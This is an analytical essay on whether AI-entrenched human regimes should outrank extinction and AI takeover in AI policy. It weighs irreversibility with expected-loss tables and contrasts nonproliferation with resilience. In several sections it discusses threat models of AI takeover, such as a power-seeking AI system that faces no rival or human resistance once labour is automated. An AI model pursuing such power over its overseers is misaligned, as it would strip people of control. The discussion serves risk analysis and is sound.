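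The German clause is also hard to enforce, because it depends on judges, officials and soldiers in each generation being willing to disobey a government that broke it. An AI system could enforce the clause more reliably, but only if it were strong enough to defeat any government that tried to break it. Whoever could change that system's instructions would hold the kind of power that the clause exists to prevent.

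## Using irreversibility to rank systemic harms higher

Extinction and a permanent regime both take away people's chance to correct a serious mistake. This similarity is an argument for giving systemic harms higher priority in AI policy than they usually get.

### The argument in premises

Four premises lead to this conclusion:

- People should weigh possible harms by their size and duration as well as by their probability.
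- A regime that entrenched its power through AI could last as long as extinction would.
- Such a regime is more likely than extinction.
- It is no harder to prevent.

Because a permanent regime would probably destroy less of each year's value than extinction, its higher probability has to make up the difference. Let p be the chance of the regime, q the chance of extinction, and L the regime's loss relative to extinction, from the exit-rate formula. If the same effort would remove the same share of either risk, entrenched power deserves priority when p × L is greater than q, or

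p/q > 1/L.

The table applies this to the earlier figures, in which the regime halves the value of every year and civilization otherwise lasts 10,000 years on average.

| Entrenched regime | Loss relative to extinction | How many times likelier than extinction it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts 200 years on average | 1% | 102 |
| Has a 10% chance of being permanent, and otherwise lasts 200 years on average | 6% | 17 |
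| Lasts 100,000 years on average | 45% | 2.2 |
| Lasts 200 years on average, but civilization has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year | 33% | 3 |

If extinction had a 1% chance, the 200-year regime in the top row could not outrank it even if the regime were certain to arise. The regime with a 10% chance of permanence would outrank extinction only if it were at least 17% likely, and the 100,000-year regime only if it were at least 2.2% likely. This last threshold would be lower if the extinction came from a pandemic that spared other mammals. On MacAskill's estimates of who might replace us, the 100,000-year regime would then deserve priority even if it were only about half as likely as the pandemic.

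Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust this exercise, since they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating AI risks. But the multiples don't require an estimate of either probability. They only show how many times more likely than extinction someone must think entrenched power is before ranking it first.

How preventable each risk is could matter as much as duration. If a year's work removed 10% of the extinction risk but only 5% of the risk of entrenched power, every multiple would double. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research argues that work on lock-in is neglected and could have a very high impact. If so, early efforts might achieve a lot, though the post carries a warning that its ideas are slightly outdated and its classification somewhat arbitrary. But some people would benefit from entrenched power and often have a say in whether anyone prevents it, whereas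 almost nobody wants humanity to die out.

### Whether lasting entrenchment is likelier than extinction

MacAskill comes closest to defending the claim about likelihood. Writing for Forethought, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction and AI takeover.

Variance falls when an event settles something that had been uncertain. Suppose the future is equally likely to be good, with a value of 100, or worthless. The variance is then 2,500. Learning whether a 3% risk of extinction comes true removes only about 3% of it, because extinction probably won't happen, and whether the future will be good will then still be uncertain. Now suppose that one of two countries, each equally likely, will come to dominate the world, and that the chance of a good future is 70% under one and 30% under the other. Learning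 which country has won removes 16% of the variance, over five times as much.

If those chances were 55% and 45%, it would remove only 1%. MacAskill's claim therefore depends on his view that human-run futures differ greatly in value, which is a moral judgment as well as a forecast.

Even if he is right, his claim only partly supports the premise that entrenched power is more likely than extinction, because it also counts good institutions that last. Some of his sources of lasting change involve no ruler, such as religious or political extremists who might use future technology to edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their convictions. He also does not claim that these other sources deserve more work than AI takeover does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was looking for neglected challenges "in the same ballpark of importance".

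Others doubt that anyone could stay ahead for long. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a late 2026 column, predicts that the first lab with a fully self-improving model will lead by perhaps a month or two, unless it disables or destroys its competitors. Rivals could hire its staff or find techniques that put them ahead, and Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. Such a short lead is a good reason to doubt that one company could dominate the world by having the best model. It is a weaker reason to doubt that governments could entrench themselves at home, because a government that has to control only its own population doesn't need better AI than its neighbors have.

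### Borrowing the assumption of AGI

The premises about duration and likelihood may each be defensible, but the usual defenses assume different futures.

The arguments that power could become nearly permanent assume AGI. MacAskill does so explicitly, citing a forecast from the site Metaculus that gives AGI, on one definition, a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But AGI would also make an AI takeover more likely. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar explains how automation could concentrate power by lowering the value of human labor, by giving small groups large AI workforces, and perhaps by putting one developer far ahead of the rest. Each of these would also help an AI system that sought power for itself. People whose work had been automated could not resist the system by striking, and the leading developer's systems might face no rival able to stop them.

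The normal-technology view makes a takeover look unlikely because it denies that AI will soon be able to replace people almost everywhere. But on that assumption, a regime would still need people and could lose their cooperation.

The next table shows how much it matters to distinguish the two views. Its probabilities are illustrative, and it assumes a takeover is as bad as extinction.

| Assumptions | Chance of an entrenched regime | Loss from that regime relative to extinction | Chance of AI takeover | Expected loss from the regime | Expected loss from takeover |
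|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a normal technology | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AGI arrives | 10% | 45% | 10% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Regime's duration with AGI, takeover risk without it | 10% | 45% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.1% |

Someone who mixes the two views, as in the bottom row, will conclude that the regime is 45 times as serious as a takeover. If they apply either view consistently, the regime is at most about as serious as a takeover.

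Being unsure which view is right doesn't justify the mixture. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the expected loss is about 2.3% from the regime and 5% from a takeover. Nearly all of both losses comes from the case where AGI arrives, so the ranking depends mainly on what would happen then.

If AGI does arrive, much depends on alignment. Suppose that failed alignment always leads to AI takeover, and that successful alignment leads 23% of the time to near-permanent rule by fewer than 25 people, a figure borrowed from the LessWrong forecast of who might gain control. Entrenched power is then the greater risk only if alignment has more than about an 81% chance of succeeding. If only half of the failures led to takeover, the threshold would be about 68%. So people who are confident that AI will do what its owners want have a much better case for worrying mainly about entrenched human power.

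### Whether normal technology keeps the old exits open

One way to answer this objection is to identify AI that could make a regime nearly permanent but couldn't seize power itself. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would need only human-level systems to enforce its rules. Systems good enough to patrol streets and read everyone's messages might come well before any that could outwit their owners. This answer works only if the normal-technology view allows for such systems.

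In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If so, a ruler's automated police would still employ thousands of supervisors, who could bring him down if enough of them refused to cooperate. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes a similar near-term view shared by the normal-technology camp and the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both expect AI to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability, so a regime that replaced its soldiers with AI before then would be taking a serious risk.

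Narayanan gives a more detailed reason in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the product, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most of the code, but people still do the rest, partly because somebody has to be accountable to the customer.

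The accountability part of this argument may apply poorly to a dictatorship. Customers, courts and voters insist that a person answer for the mistakes of a company or ministry, but a ruler whom nobody can hold to account doesn't need a human to blame. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggests that companies built around AI from the start might do without much of the human judgment that existing companies need. A new security service built around AI might do the same.

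Critics also doubt that "normal" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives being able to hand most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. If a chief executive could do that, a head of government might too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, adds that organizations already give AI access to consequential decisions. Its example is the Pentagon's request to use a leading model for all lawful purposes, potentially including autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance.

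That critic also rejects the comparison of takeover with an asteroid strike and likens the risk to that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices about how people use AI. The critic thinks even an unlikely risk deserves priority when the loss would be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about how to make decisions when nobody can measure the odds.

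The normal-technology view covers only a limited period. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that parts of their framework may eventually need revising, but that nobody can usefully anticipate that far ahead. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and don't try to predict what comes after it. Their view therefore gives us good reason to think that people could remove an entrenched regime in the next few decades, but much less reason to think they still could in 2100.

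Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), pays more attention to faster progress. It announces a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Their first tests suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor et al. still expect human institutions to limit how fast AI changes society. But if agents passed such tests in a few years, the assumption behind near-permanent regimes would become more plausible, and so would a takeover.

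### Replies that need less than permanence

Someone who wants to rank systemic harms higher can reply that a regime doesn't have to last as long as extinction to deserve priority. One version of this reply is that many people care mainly about those alive now and their children and grandchildren, so for them a harm that lasts two centuries might as well be permanent. This is roughly the case with a multiple of 3 in the first table. The argument doesn't depend on AGI, because ordinary police states have lasted for generations. The harm isn't speculative either, since almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

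Milder harms also rank higher when the expected future is short. Suppose that job losses cost humanity 5% of each year's value for about 20 years. If civilization has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year, these losses would need to be about 120 times as likely as extinction to rank equally with it. If they were certain, they would outrank an extinction risk below about 0.8%. With a 10,000-year future, they would need to be about 10,000 times as likely as extinction.

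But accepting this reply largely means giving up the argument from irreversibility. Over a short horizon, a permanent regime is only 50% worse than a 200-year one, so the ranking depends mainly on how bad conditions are now and how likely they are to get worse. The formula's omission of the deaths in an extinction also matters more, because someone who cares mostly about people now alive has a strong reason to fear an event that would kill all of them.

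### Regimes that last until AGI arrives

Temporary entrenchment may still determine who holds power when permanent entrenchment becomes possible. MacAskill thinks rulers could already start on this path, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. His hopeful example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over two centuries. If the United States led in superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders' decision would shape the very long run.

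The same could happen with worse values. Suppose a regime entrenches itself with today's kind of AI and has a 1 in 200 chance of ending each year, which gives it about a 78% chance of still being in power after 50 years. If there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives then, and a surviving regime has a 50% chance of using it to become permanent, the chance of permanence is about 19%. The expected loss from the regime then rises from 1% to about 10% of the loss from extinction. To match extinction's expected loss, the regime needs to be about 10 times as likely as extinction, instead of 102 times.

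This calculation assumes that someone better would otherwise have been in charge when AGI arrived. If a different ruler would have imposed something just as bad in half of those cases, the multiple is about 18. The reply also assumes AGI again, and with it the risk of takeover. But that assumption is explicit, and the reply doesn't depend on today's regimes being permanent.

The irreversibility argument applies only to some systemic harms, mainly those that affect who controls courts, elections, armies and AI companies. A group can gain that control without a coup. In the opening scenario of Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, Americans still vote and grow richer, and most are content, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what people believe. Such a country might look free for years, but its oligarchs would be well placed to keep control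 once AI could do the work of their remaining human allies.

### Harms that weaken the ability to correct mistakes

Systemic harms may also make other AI disasters harder to recover from. A society with a trusted press, independent courts and competent officials is more likely to notice that an AI system has gone wrong and respond. The loss of skills that worries Kim and colleagues could also hinder recovery, because a hospital whose staff can no longer work without AI will struggle when the AI fails.

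In the earlier example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of recovery gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe without recovery. If reversible damage to institutions cut the chance of recovery to 60%, the chance of a catastrophe without recovery would double to 4%.

This reply holds on both views of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity would help against both human attackers and misaligned AI. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They could hardly rely on unreformed institutions, since Narayanan says research and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up after social media began having massive effects.

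Nobody has measured how much distrust or inequality reduces the chance of recovery, so the drop from 80% to 60% is only an example. Concentrated power might even help in some emergencies, if one government could shut down a dangerous system without persuading anyone. People who accept this reply may still see extinction as the main thing to avoid, and healthy institutions as a means of avoiding it.

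### Whether the argument only adds tyranny to the list

A skeptic could accept nearly everything so far and conclude only that irreversible AI-entrenched power belongs on the list of existential risks. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions already cover a permanent dystopia. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss the choice among lasting states in which humanity survives separately from the risk of early extinction. On this reading, people who work on existential risk should take their own definitions more seriously, but job loss and bias should rank no higher than before.

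For most of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor list, this reading seems right. Job losses in a particular occupation are terrible for those affected, but later generations train for other work. Polluted news can improve when better sources appear. Over the long term, neither harm can outrank extinction on grounds of irreversibility unless it helps create something that lasts. Concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule could do that directly. Inequality could do so if the rich captured the state.

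The skeptic's reading is too narrow in one respect, because a permanent loss can be small and still matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, questions why people who care about more than extinction should care only about drastic losses. Suppose that a world constitution enforced by AI denied one minority equal rights forever, and that this reduced the value of every year by 5%. The loss would be 5% of the loss from extinction, and about five times the loss from a 200-year regime that halved the value of every year. Bias could therefore move up the ranking if someone built it into institutions that nobody could amend. Ordinary bias in a hiring system would not, because the system's owner can replace it next year.

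### Safeguards that work against each other

The ranking matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, defenses against a superintelligence can conflict with defenses against human domination.

The main conflict is over nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Governments might restrict chip exports, require a license to build advanced models, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If superintelligence were the main danger, these policies would help because a few developers are easier to watch than thousands. But they would also give those few developers far more power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

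Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they describe as the capacity to deal with harm. They divide it into four groups of measures. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting foundations of democracy such as the free press, building up expertise and transparency, and developing specific defenses such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes releasing open models and spreading authority among several regulators. They acknowledge that the fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course.

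The first table can be used to weigh the risks in such conflicts. A regime expected to last 100,000 years has to be 2.2 times as likely as extinction to cause the same expected loss. A policy that cuts the chance of a takeover as bad as extinction by one percentage point is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 2.2 points to the chance of such a regime. If central control of AI cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 7% and raised the risk of the regime from 10% to 15%, it would do slightly more good than harm. If it raised the risk of the regime to 20%, it would do more harm than good. If the AI's civilization would be worth half as much as ours, the threshold falls to 1.1 points, and central control would do more harm than good even if it raised the risk of the regime only to 15%.

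In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan extended their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discussed their claim that AI is a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They report that Thompson accepted their account of slow economic change but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies could release.

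They reply that such restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They fear this would become a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and research, so they are using irreversibility to argue against a safeguard.

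Resilience is also hard to build. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transition to be rough, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They say governments neglect resilience because so many institutions have to cooperate. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and competent administration. So the measures least likely to entrench power depend on effective government, which systemic harms may weaken.

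Some of their critics support similar policies for different reasons. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their conclusions about resilience and decentralization may be correct, but argues that this is because AI is abnormal and defenses must not slow down while adversaries improve their attacks. It also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control over the technology's direction, which could concentrate power in another way.

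### What a preference for reversible measures would choose

If nobody can settle which danger is greater, a government might prefer safeguards it can undo if it turns out to be wrong. This follows the reasoning about option value, and it leads to a different ranking of the proposals than either camp's.

| Measure | What undoing it would take | What it might make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defenses for hospitals, power grids and laboratories | Ending the funding | Little, apart from the cost |
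| Tests before release that give defenders a head start | Dropping the requirement | Slight delays, and some added power for the testers |
| Limits on chip exports | Repealing the rule, though other countries may have built their own industry by then | Dependence on a few producers |
| Licenses for all advanced models | Repeal, if those who gain power from licensing allow it | Concentration of power |
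| Releasing a powerful open-weight model | Nobody can recall the copies | Misuse, or loss of control if the model is dangerous |

Defenses and tests look worthwhile however one ranks the harms. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves place voluntary pre-release tests low on their scale of how extraordinary an intervention is, because the tests could give defenders time to prepare.

The last two rows are harder to choose between. A license system can be reversed in law but perhaps not in practice, while a released model can't be taken back. The permanence of a release is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course. A government that regretted allowing one release could only stop the next, whereas a government that waited could still allow the release later. If public models are only a few months behind the leading ones, as they say, a short delay would do little harm,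 but it wouldn't help much unless defenders used the time.

Whether a restriction stays temporary depends on who can end it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also recall that the public accepted new government powers when attacks following the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. A licensing system for AI would be easier to end, like the encryption controls, if it expired unless legislators renewed it, and if companies, researchers and citizens could challenge it before judges the licensing agency did not appoint.
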